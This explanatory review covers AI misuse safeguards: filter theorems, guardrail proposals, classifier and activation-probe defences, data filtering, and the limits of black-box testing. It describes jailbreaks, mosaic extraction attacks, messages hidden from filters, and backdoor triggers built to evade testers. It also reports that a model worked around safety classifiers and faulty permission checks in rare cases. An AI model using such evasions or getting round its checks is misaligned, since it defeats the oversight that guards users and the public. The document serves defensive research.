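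Even if a service permitted only two answers, such as "yes" and "no", a user could extract a forbidden text by asking for one binary digit at a time, provided the service accepted the instructions for doing so. At eight digits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 questions.

Glukhov and colleagues also note that this method works only if the user knows how to fit the pieces together, which may be the hardest part of the project. For example, a model that will print any letter of the alphabet has not given away a secret formula, because only someone who already had the formula could put the letters in order. They conclude that the danger needs assessing case by case.

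Access to the model's internals would not help much against mosaic prompts. If only the user knows the plan, the model's activations in each conversation reflect an ordinary request. The evidence is in the record of the user's earlier requests. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, with monitoring of users and controls on which tools and data an untrusted person's requests can reach. They did not analyse methods that read a model's internal representations, but they suspected that guarantees would be hard to establish for these methods too.

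A provider could restrict a model to requests and answers it has approved in advance. Ball and colleagues argue that filters that look for suspicious text must fail in the worst case, because a hidden message can look entirely normal. This is right for open-ended conversation, but a short list of approved questions or answers leaves no room for a hidden message. Such a service would be safer than a general chatbot but much less useful.

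### Can intelligence be separated from judgment?

In their 2025 preprint, Ball and colleagues drew from the two theorems the philosophical conclusion that an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They illustrated the arrangement they reject with a brain in a vat that supplies the intelligence, connected to the world through two filters, one for requests and one for answers, that supply the judgment.

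This claim appeared in the preprint's title. The version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has a more technical title about barriers to filtering, and its abstract omits the claim. Ball and colleagues kept the claim in an appendix as one way to interpret their results, and Gluch and colleagues still used it as a slogan in their April 2026 lecture notes.

The appendix applies the claim to the "Scientist AI" that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They identify three components of agency: intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and the pursuit of goals. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, have no goals and be able to do little except answer questions. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true.

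Bengio and colleagues suggest using this system as a guardrail for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule and estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action. In the insurer's case, a rule against discrimination might forbid only the explicit use of ethnicity, or also stand-ins such as postcodes. To use invented figures, if the guardrail estimated a 30 per cent risk that the plan would violate the broader reading and the threshold was 5 per cent, it would block the plan.

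To work, the guardrail has to estimate whether the plan discriminates, rather than predict whether somebody would call it discriminatory. A system trained to imitate text learns people's lies and mistakes along with the facts. Bengio and colleagues want their system to treat a statement's truth as one possible cause of someone writing it, alongside others such as the writer's motives. They present this as a research plan, so the dispute is about whether such a guardrail could work in principle.

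Ball and colleagues object that a Scientist AI weaker than the agent could not reliably block harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues had already required the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards, and the input-filter theorem is a good argument for that requirement. The two sides are also discussing different separations. The Scientist AI separates intelligence from goals, but as a guardrail it still has both intelligence and judgment. The theorems don't show that a capable judge must be part of the system it judges.

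Ball and colleagues also raise the objection that a guardrail as capable as the agent would make the agent unnecessary. But a Scientist AI only estimates probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues think developers may build agents regardless of the risks. The objection still has some force because, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. Anyone who could do that safely would have less reason to pay for two powerful systems.

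Ball and colleagues also question why a trustworthy Scientist AI would need a second AI to check it. But an honest system can still be misused, since someone could ask it how to design a biological weapon and receive an accurate answer. Bengio and colleagues give this as a reason to have another instance of the Scientist AI assess whether an answer is safe to release.

The argument about agency is the least convincing. Ball and colleagues infer from the output-filter theorem that agency is sometimes indispensable, because the only way to judge how harmful an action is may be to carry it out. If so, an agent would discover the harm only after causing it. Moving judgment into the model would not solve this, because the theorem puts H′ out of reach of both the model and the filter. A trial also doesn't require an AI with goals of its own. The insurer's staff could test the plan on last year's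 records and see who would have lost cover.

The output-filter theorem is a more serious problem for the guardrail, and a probability threshold does not avoid it. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a hidden instruction and nobody can tell it from the rest. The best available estimate of the risk is then 0.1 per cent for every answer, so the guardrail must allow them all or block them all.

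Bengio and colleagues write that more research is needed to establish whether a guardrail could guarantee absolute safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals. They suspect that stronger guarantees would require constraints on the agent's design, and suggest starting with an agent built from a Scientist AI.

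## How do deployed safeguards use what happens inside the model?

Companies first protected their models with separate guard models that read text, and some have since added probes that read the protected model's activations. Anthropic has published measurements from both stages, so readers can see what the probes added.

### Guard models that read text

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field such as chemical weapons. A novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions and couldn't tell which answers were wrong, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is much less dangerous.

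Their defence starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of allowed and forbidden content. It allows explanations of school chemistry, for instance, but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each category, and other programs translate them, paraphrase them and combine them with known jailbreak techniques. The researchers then fine-tune two language models on these examples. One checks each request. The other estimates, after every token of the answer, whether the complete answer will be harmful, so the system can cut the answer off partway through a sentence.

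Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to 15,000 dollars for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so they built an improved version. In automated tests, it refused more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the model without classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. Anthropic reported that participants in a bug bounty still found one universal jailbreak.

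*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traced some later attacks to the separation between the two classifiers. The output classifier never saw the request, and some answers are recognisably harmful only alongside it. The researchers replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation. Testers found two serious failures in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. A failure counted as serious if a single attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

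The exchange classifier used 50 per cent more compute because a larger model now had to read the answers. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a cascade, in which a small guard model screened every exchange and passed about 10 per cent to a larger, more accurate one. The small model could raise many false alarms because each one led only to a second check. But it still accounted for about 77 per cent of the system's compute because it had to process all the traffic. A probe can do this screening with almost no extra compute.

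### How a linear probe works

A linear probe scores every token the model reads or writes. It multiplies each of the token's activations by a separate weight, then adds up the results and a constant to get the score, *z*. The formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns the score into a probability of harm, so a score of zero means 50 per cent.

Suppose a probe reads only three activations (a real one reads thousands), with weights 1.5, 2 and −1 and a constant of −2. If the activations for one token are 2, −0.5 and 1, the score is 3 − 1 − 1 − 2 = −1, which converts to a 27 per cent probability of harm. If the next token's activations are 3, 0.5 and 1, the score is 4.5 + 1 − 1 − 2 = 2.5, which converts to 92 per cent.

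Researchers find the probe's weights by running labelled conversations through the model, recording the activations and adjusting the probe until its scores match the labels. The model does not change. Cunningham and colleagues found that two refinements mattered a lot.

They averaged the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training and used a running average in deployment. Without averaging, one token with an unusually high score could cause a harmless answer to be blocked. If four tokens score −3, −3, 4 and −3, the third alone would correspond to a 98 per cent probability of harm, but the average of −1.25 corresponds to 22 per cent.

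The other refinement addresses labels that apply to whole conversations. Two conversations might open with the same harmless chemistry question, with only one going on to ask about weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 per cent estimate of harm throughout the shared opening, since half the examples that begin this way are harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each token's error in proportion to e<sup>*z*</sup>, where *z* is the token's score, so a token that scores 2 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −4. The probe then receives almost no penalty for rating the opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation.

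The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each of 8,192 activations, or about 16,000 operations per token. A language model needs roughly two operations per weight for every token, so a guard model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion, and a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion. The probe therefore needs about a millionth as many operations as the guard model. Reading every layer takes more computation, but Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on 46 layers of 4,096 activations would need 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small guard model.

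The probe needs little extra computation because it uses activations that the protected model already produces as it processes the conversation. A separate guard model has to interpret the conversation again from the text.

### What the probe added to Anthropic's system

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. They set each classifier to refuse 0.1 per cent of a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The probe let through about 1.4 per cent of the attacks, fewer than the small guard model and nearly as few as the larger one. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

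The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent to a guard model, which scores them too. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's 55 per cent of the weight. The table compares this system with its predecessors.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Production requests refused | Serious failures per million attempts |
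|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cascade of two guard models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then guard model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The clearest benefit is the reduction in compute. Dropping the small guard model and sending 5.5 per cent of traffic to the larger one, instead of 10 per cent, is enough to explain the fall from 27.8 to 3.5. If the last-generation system increased the compute needed to run the model by the 23.7 per cent that Sharma and colleagues measured, the new one increases it by less than 1 per cent.

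The probe did not reduce refusals, since the cascade without one refused slightly fewer requests than the final system. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025, but their own version of the last-generation system refused only 0.073 per cent.

The improvement in robustness is uncertain. Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious failure and no universal jailbreak. At the cascade's failure rate, that many attempts would have produced one or two failures. The systems also guarded different models, and the rewards and some of the questions changed between rounds. The bounty programme had found no universal jailbreaks for the cascade either, but outside experts later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. The recorded attacks are better evidence that the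 probe adds protection, though those attackers were not trying to defeat a probe.

### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tackled the harder task of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests closely resemble the questions that security staff ask every day. Someone who asks how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 may be trying to prevent another break-in.

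Their probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes the user's input. The researchers trained most of them on short prompts and found that the usual designs failed on very long ones. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99 per cent of the attacks hidden in long prompts, because averaging diluted the attacks' high scores. If ten tokens in a 900,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is still about −0.9999.

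Using the highest score instead of the average solves that problem but causes false alarms, since a long harmless text is likely to contain something that scores high by chance. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but also flagged 82 per cent of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that takes a weighted average within every run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. A single odd token is then less likely to trigger a false alarm, and a short harmful passage can still produce a high score. Another design also worked when trained directly on long prompts, but this made training 22 times as expensive.

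The next table shows the percentage of errors in each test. In the last column, a separate copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash acts as a guard and reads the prompt as text.

| Test | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
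| Very long harmless prompts | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks in long prompts | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks that develop over a conversation | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| New disguises written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the guard and does better on several tests. The guard is much better at catching attacks that are disguised in new ways or develop gradually. It also has a slightly lower overall error, at 2.0 per cent compared with the probe's 2.6 per cent, on a measure that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Using the guard only for the 8 per cent of prompts on which the probe was least certain produced a lower error than either achieved alone, although the uncertainty ranges are wide.

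These results informed the probes that Google has put into public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Their false-alarm rates, though far higher, are not comparable with Anthropic's 0.05 per cent, because Anthropic measured refusals across all traffic, very little of which concerns weapons, while most of Google's tests used prompts chosen because they are hard to classify.

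### A test on a small open model

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a larger kind of probe for Llama 3.1 8B, a model that anyone can download. The probe is a six-layer neural network with 12.6 million weights that reads the activations of Llama's final layer at the last token of the prompt. It runs once per prompt and takes under a millisecond, while generating an answer typically takes 50 to 500 milliseconds.

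On AEGIS 2.0, a collection of labelled prompts and conversations, the probe caught 81 per cent of the harmful items, and 86 per cent of the items it flagged were harmful. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 83.5 per cent, compared with 77.3 for Llama Guard 3 and 81.9 for WildGuard, another guard model. On a second collection, BeaverTails, its F1 score was 82.7 per cent, and several guard models scored higher. The probe was trained on examples from the same collections as the test, an advantage that general-purpose guards probably lacked.

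The probe's best result, 99.1 per cent, comes from a collection that includes jailbreaks, but Khatri and colleagues used only the plainly worded prompts and had not yet tested the probe against deliberate attacks. The probe would also need a much stricter threshold in a product. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the AEGIS figures would mean false alarms on about 13 per cent of the harmless ones.

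Khatri and colleagues argue that reading activations gives defenders information that an outside attacker can't see, while a text filter does not. This is an advantage, but attackers still influence the activations through their prompts.

### Why reading activations is no guarantee

A probe narrows the computation gap between a model and its filter, but it adds very little computation of its own and can find only patterns it was trained to recognise. In the Gemini results, the averaging probe missed nearly all the attacks in long prompts, while another probe on the same model caught 97 per cent. The activations therefore contained evidence that the averaging probe failed to extract.

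In other cases the evidence may be absent, as it might be in the insurer's plan to drop forty postcodes. Some activations may also mislead a probe. A cascade adds another risk because exchanges the probe does not flag never reach the guard model. In Anthropic's system, these make up more than 94 per cent of traffic.

### What companies run now

Separate classifiers remain central to protecting the most capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in these fields and is available only to organisations and individuals that Anthropic has vetted.

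These safeguards block a lot of legitimate work. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5, classifiers, which it describes as smaller AI systems, blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic accepted many false alarms because a single misuse could be catastrophic. The cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1 raise fewer false alarms than those on Fable 5 did at launch, but they still block some harmless requests by design. The refusal rate of 0.05 per cent applies to one system guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5, and users of newer models who work in biology or security may be refused far more often.

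### Safeguards in the weights

Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, so no additional program has to run when the model is in use. The training works well on plain requests but much less well under attack, where Anthropic's unguarded model refused only 14 per cent of requests.

One explanation is that the training leaves the underlying knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which fine-tuning usually added a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and a little further training could remove the wrapper. The paper reports that existing methods often fail after a few dozen steps of training intended to undo them.

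*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) develops this into a general argument. A model's support for a given request is the set of answers to which it gives a probability above zero. Safety training preserves support if every answer in that set still has a probability above zero afterwards. Such training can make a harmful answer in the set a thousand times less likely, but it can't make it impossible.

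Dutt and colleagues then add a filter that can examine only a limited number of candidate answers and must pick one, so it will pick a harmful answer whenever all the candidates are harmful. If each candidate independently has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, all four out of four will be harmful in one request in 10,000 on average. Adding candidates lowers this probability but never brings it to zero.

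This is correct, but it is a weaker result than it seems. A language model normally gives every token some probability above zero, so every possible text is in its support, even if its training data included nothing about biology. The practical risk depends on how small the probability of a harmful answer is. A harmful answer with a probability of one in a thousand will appear about a thousand times in a million requests, and one with a probability of one in 10<sup>30</sup> will never appear in practice. The argument also doesn't apply to a filter that may refuse to answer at all.

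Dutt and colleagues let filters examine up to 64 candidates. For the largest model, with 120 billion weights, the simplest filter reduced the rate of harmful answers from 24 per cent with one candidate to 12 per cent with 16 and 9 per cent with 64. They interpret this as the rate levelling off above zero, but the drop from 12 to 9 per cent suggests that it was still falling. They also identified harm mainly by keywords, a method that can misclassify a harmless explanation as dangerous. Their "white-box" filter scores the text, its length and rough signs of confidence but doesn't read activations, so we can't draw conclusions about probes from its results.

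The fine-tuning experiments that O'Brien and colleagues describe give better support to the weaker conclusion that refusal training hides dangerous knowledge more than it removes it. How much this matters depends on who controls the model.

### When users have the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model on their own machines without the developer's filters. They can also leave out probes, which read the model's activations but are separate from its weights. Users can fine-tune the model too, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The remaining safeguards are those in the weights, and they are useful only if they survive further training.

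O'Brien and colleagues tried to build such a safeguard by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and removed documents on biology topics with possible military or terrorist uses. Their filter first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the main collection. In the simplest version, they removed all of these. In another, they used a small classifier to identify harmless documents among those flagged in the final phase of training, and put them back. The filtering required less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

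A training-data filter can take longer to run than a filter on users' requests, because no user is waiting for an answer. This one ran for a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. It can also err on the side of removing too much, since losing some harmless documents did not measurably reduce the models' other abilities.

The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about the removed topics. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about those topics, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues compared this with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful topics. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

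The main limitation of filtering is that a model can still use information in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood further training and supplied passages used together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can already find the right passage gains less from the model's help.

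The models were also small by current standards, and the tests measured factual knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make them. Filtering seems best suited to harms that depend on specialised facts. It is less clear which documents a developer could remove to stop a model from deceiving its users.

The same limitation could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive knowledge out of the model and storing it in a database that the model can access only in conversations with trusted users. Vetted scientists would then have the information, and anyone else who jailbroke the model could extract much less.

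### The case for several layers

Combining safeguards helps most when they make different mistakes. If two safeguards each miss 10 per cent of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, 1 per cent of attacks will get past both. If they miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a guard model agreed less closely than those of two guard models, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with the larger guard stopped more of the recorded attacks than combining the two guards, and used less computation. The researchers chose the best weighting of the scores using the test data, so the gain may be somewhat overstated, but equal weights did almost as well.

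External filters also have practical advantages that a probe or further training can't fully match. They can be updated quickly. With Constitutional Classifiers, developers can add a new danger to the written list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without changing the main model. Anthropic ran bug bounties on three generations of its classifiers for biological weapons between April and September 2026. A probe is also quick to train, but it works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so each new model needs a new probe. The same text filter can protect several models, including one from another company whose internals are inaccessible.

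A text filter is also easier to test than a probe. An outside evaluator can run the filter on recorded conversations and count its mistakes without access to the model it protects. To test a probe the same way, the evaluator would need that model's activations for every conversation.

Separate guards are also less affected by faults in the main model. If a new round of training makes a model more willing to help with dangerous requests, or changes how it represents them, a text filter still works as before. However, a model that can take actions can sometimes get around a separate guard. According to the September system card, Anthropic's internal monitoring turned up rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. These cases and some related behaviour made up less than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions.

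Some checks can also take longer than a user would wait. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic describes classifiers that block harmful exchanges as they happen, and more powerful ones that examine conversations afterwards for signs of jailbreaks. The slower classifiers can't prevent the first harmful answer, but they can reveal an attack that the faster ones missed.

All external checks, including probes, work only if the company keeps them running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one such safeguard did not cover a large volume of traffic. Refusal training stays in effect when a filter is off, so it is worth keeping even though attackers often get past it.

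## What can testing from the outside prove?

Black-box tests of a model and its safeguards can prove that the system fails and measure how often it fails on a given kind of request. They can't prove that it never fails, and the failure rate in testing may be a poor guide to the rate in use.

### What tests do well

If a model gives a tester working instructions for a nerve agent, that output proves the model can produce them, and the tester doesn't need to look inside it. Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for an audit because it provides this kind of evidence. An auditor who finds few women in a hiring tool's training data has reason to suspect bias, but the tool might still treat women fairly. If the tool gives the same application a lower score under a woman's name, the auditor has observed unfair treatment directly.

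Black-box tests also work on any model. If a developer replaces the whole design, the auditor can run the same tests again without learning how the new one works. Cen and Alur contrast auditing a program with auditing human recruiters, who could hide their prejudices during the audit. An auditor can have a program score the same application as many times as they like. Cen and Alur conclude that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, although this assumes that the model can't detect that it is being tested.

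Tests are especially good at measuring averages. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, which mainly reports how often a tool selects people from different groups. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/η)/(2*t*<sup>2</sup>) random samples are enough to measure a rate to within *t* with probability at least 1 − η. About 2,050 randomly sampled applications are therefore enough to measure a selection rate to within 3 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, however complicated the tool is.

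A claim that a model *never* explains how to make a nerve agent is harder to check, because it concerns the worst answer and not the average one. Cen and Alur describe an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor presumes that a system complies with a rule and looks for evidence that it doesn't. Enough evidence can overturn the presumption, but finding none doesn't confirm it. Local Law 144 calls for "statistically significant" audits without specifying the presumption. If auditors presume compliance, an employer benefits from handing over as little data as possible. Regulators could reverse the presumption and make the employer prove that the tool is fair. That is a reasonable demand for selection rates, but no amount of testing would prove that a model never explains how to make a nerve agent.

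### How many tests would it take?

Let ε be the fraction of test inputs that trigger some dangerous behaviour. The probability that *m* independent random inputs all fail to trigger it is (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>, which is slightly less than *e*<sup>−ε*m*</sup>. A tester therefore needs about ln(1/η)/ε queries to reduce the probability of missing the behaviour to η. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, η is 0.05 and the tester needs about 3/ε queries.

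| Share of test inputs that trigger the behaviour | Queries for a 95% chance of seeing it | Queries for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |

If a model passes 10,000 random tests, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs of the same kind. A service that handles a million similar requests a day could still fail about 300 times.

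These figures assume that a triggering input always produces the behaviour. But a model samples its words, so the same question can get 99 refusals and then a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful questions in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama 3.1 8B always used the likeliest next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the questions. When it sampled its words and was asked each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1 to 27 per cent.

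If a trigger works only one time in a hundred, a tester needs a hundred times as many random queries to see its effect. A trigger that appears in one of every 100,000 queries would then take 30 million queries to detect instead of 300,000.

Most testers choose prompts that seem relevant instead of drawing them at random from all possible inputs. Casper and colleagues warn that this makes the results depend on the testers' assumptions. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to those prompts without fixing the underlying flaw.

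### When a trigger is rare in tests and common in use

The calculation so far describes failures on the kind of input that testers use, and real users may send different input. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data includes very little snow. On almost every trip, a customer in a snowy region might meet conditions that the testers hardly covered.

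Srivastava scores each output from 0 for harmless to 1 for the greatest harm, and defines the risk as the average score in use. A tester draws random test inputs and estimates this risk from the model's outputs. The result uses four quantities:

- ε is the largest share of test inputs that can be triggers.
- δ is the smallest share of inputs in use that can be triggers.
- *L* is the difference in average harm between triggered and ordinary outputs.
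- *m* is the number of tests.

The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on triggers. Their risks in use differ by at least δ*L*. With probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>, none of the tests hits a trigger, and the tester then sees exactly the same results from either model. Any estimate must be well off for at least one of them. Srivastava concludes that, for whichever model the method handles worse, the expected error is at least

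(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>.

Suppose triggers make up one in 100,000 test inputs but 20 per cent of inputs in use, every triggered output scores 1 and every other output scores 0, and the tester runs 10,000 tests. The tests miss the trigger about 90 per cent of the time, so the expected error is at least 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045. The tester's best strategy is to report a risk of 0.2 after seeing a failure and about 0.095 otherwise. Even then, the expected error is about 0.095, roughly twice the lower bound.

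After 10,000 tests without a failure, the tester could truthfully report that fewer than 3 in 10,000 test inputs cause a failure, even while users saw failures in one of every five requests. The reported rate would apply only to inputs like those tested, not to the requests users send.

### Can a cleverer tester do better?

A tester can also choose each prompt based on earlier answers. Cen and Alur expect this to catch more violations for the same rate of false alarms. Srivastava's second bound covers such adaptive testers, but in a setup where the triggers are scattered at random, which removes their advantage. A hash function assigns each possible input a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and the model misbehaves when the number is below ε. Earlier answers then don't help the tester choose the next prompt, and *m* queries find a trigger with probability at most *m*ε, or 10 per cent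 in the example.

The bound on the error, (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε), is much weaker. With the same numbers it is about 0.000002, some 20,000 times smaller than the bound for random testing. Scattered triggers are on average as rare in use as in tests, so a tester who reported no risk would usually be almost right. The result shows that an adaptive tester may fail to find a trigger, but not that the tester would badly underestimate the risk.

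Triggers can be nearly impossible to find and still common in use only if somebody supplies them deliberately. In Srivastava's cryptographic construction, each input has two parts, *x* and *y*, and the model misbehaves if a secret function turns *y* into *x*. The function is hard to reverse without a key called a trapdoor. Whoever controls the environment where the model is used holds the trapdoor and attaches the matching *y* to every *x*, so every input there is a trigger. If each part is 128 bits long, a tester who guesses at random finds a trigger about once in 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> attempts.

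Srivastava stresses that the tester must not be able to run the secret function. Otherwise the tester could pick any *y*, calculate *x* and submit the pair. The proof also needs the function's results to be unpredictable, and a function can be hard to reverse without meeting this condition. RSA, a trapdoor function, always turns 1 into 1, so a tester could try the pair (1, 1). A long random password stored in the model would avoid this weakness and defeat black-box testers without any cryptographic assumption. Either way, the trigger is sabotage, and the construction gives no reason to expect one in a model that nobody has tampered with.

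### Is the comparison with white-box testing fair?

Srivastava also argues that access to the model's internals gets around these limits. The argument assumes that the auditor has a probe that reports whether each input has triggered the model. The probe's quality, γ, is the share of triggers it catches plus the share of ordinary inputs it correctly passes, minus 1, so random guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. According to the theorem, the auditor can estimate the risk to within *t*, with probability at least 1 − η, from 18 ln(12/η)/(γ<sup>2</sup>*t*<sup>2</sup>) inputs from real use and as many test inputs. If the probe catches 95 per cent of triggers and passes 90 per cent of other inputs, estimating the risk to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 55,000 of each.

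The number does not depend on how rare the trigger is in tests. This seemingly large advantage over black-box testing comes from giving the white-box auditor inputs from real use, which the black-box tester lacks. If the black-box tester had them too and could score the outputs, as the white-box method also requires, Hoeffding's inequality would give the same accuracy from about 740 inputs, without a probe.

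Without inputs from real use, the white-box auditor would have much the same problem as the black-box tester. The probe detects whether the current input has triggered the model. Ordinary test inputs don't trigger it, so even a perfect probe would find nothing until the auditor happened to try a trigger.

Another problem is that the theorem uses the test inputs to estimate how much harm triggered outputs do. If one test input in 100,000 is a trigger, a sample of 55,000 will more likely than not contain none. The formulas that correct this estimate for the probe's mistakes also contain an error. In the example where 20 per cent of inputs in use are triggers and the true risk is 0.2, a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of input gives an estimate of 0.11, even with unlimited data from real use. A plain average of the scores would give 0.2.

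The theorem also assumes that the auditor knows how accurate the probe is, which can be hard to find out in practice. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they would need to measure this, because they can't confidently label an AI system's behaviour as strategically deceptive or honest. A probe for an unknown trigger has the same problem, because an auditor would need to have already found some triggered examples of the failure to measure how many triggers the probe catches.

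Angell and colleagues offer a fairer comparison, in which both methods estimate how likely a model is to answer a given question harmfully. With black-box access, a tester has to ask the question repeatedly. With access to the weights, the researchers steer the model so that harmful answers become common, sample from the steered model and correct for the change. If the steered model gives a particular harmful answer 10 per cent of the time and the original would give it 0.01 per cent of the time, each appearance counts as a thousandth of an answer. This technique, importance sampling, matched the results of repeated questioning with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but testers still need to know which question to ask.

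### Knowing where to look

A tester who suspects that snow is a problem can test in snow instead of waiting for it to turn up in random data. If one in 100,000 ordinary test drives causes a failure, but one in 100 drives in snow does, testing in snow reduces the number of drives needed from 300,000 to 300. Srivastava's bound for adaptive testers excludes this kind of knowledge because it assumes scattered triggers with nothing in common. Accidental failures often share something, though, such as a subject or a language.

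Testers may find a harmful answer sooner by rewording a question than by repeating it. Angell and colleagues had one model reword each harmful question 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. They estimated that Llama 3.1 8B had about a one in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the "best way to spread xenophobic attitudes", but a 28 per cent chance when asked for the "leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". To have a 95 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer, a tester would need about 23 million attempts with the original wording but only ten with the new one.

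A deliberate search for failures can mislead testers, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. It can turn up a failure so unusual that no user would ever cause it, or miss a common one because the testers tried the wrong inputs. Finding a failure proves that it exists, but doesn't show how often it will happen.

### Failures that come in degrees

Srivastava's unsafe model answers exactly as a safe model would unless a prompt triggers it, so testers get no warning beforehand. If the probability of a harmful answer instead rises gradually from one prompt to the next, testers can learn from prompts that haven't yet produced one.

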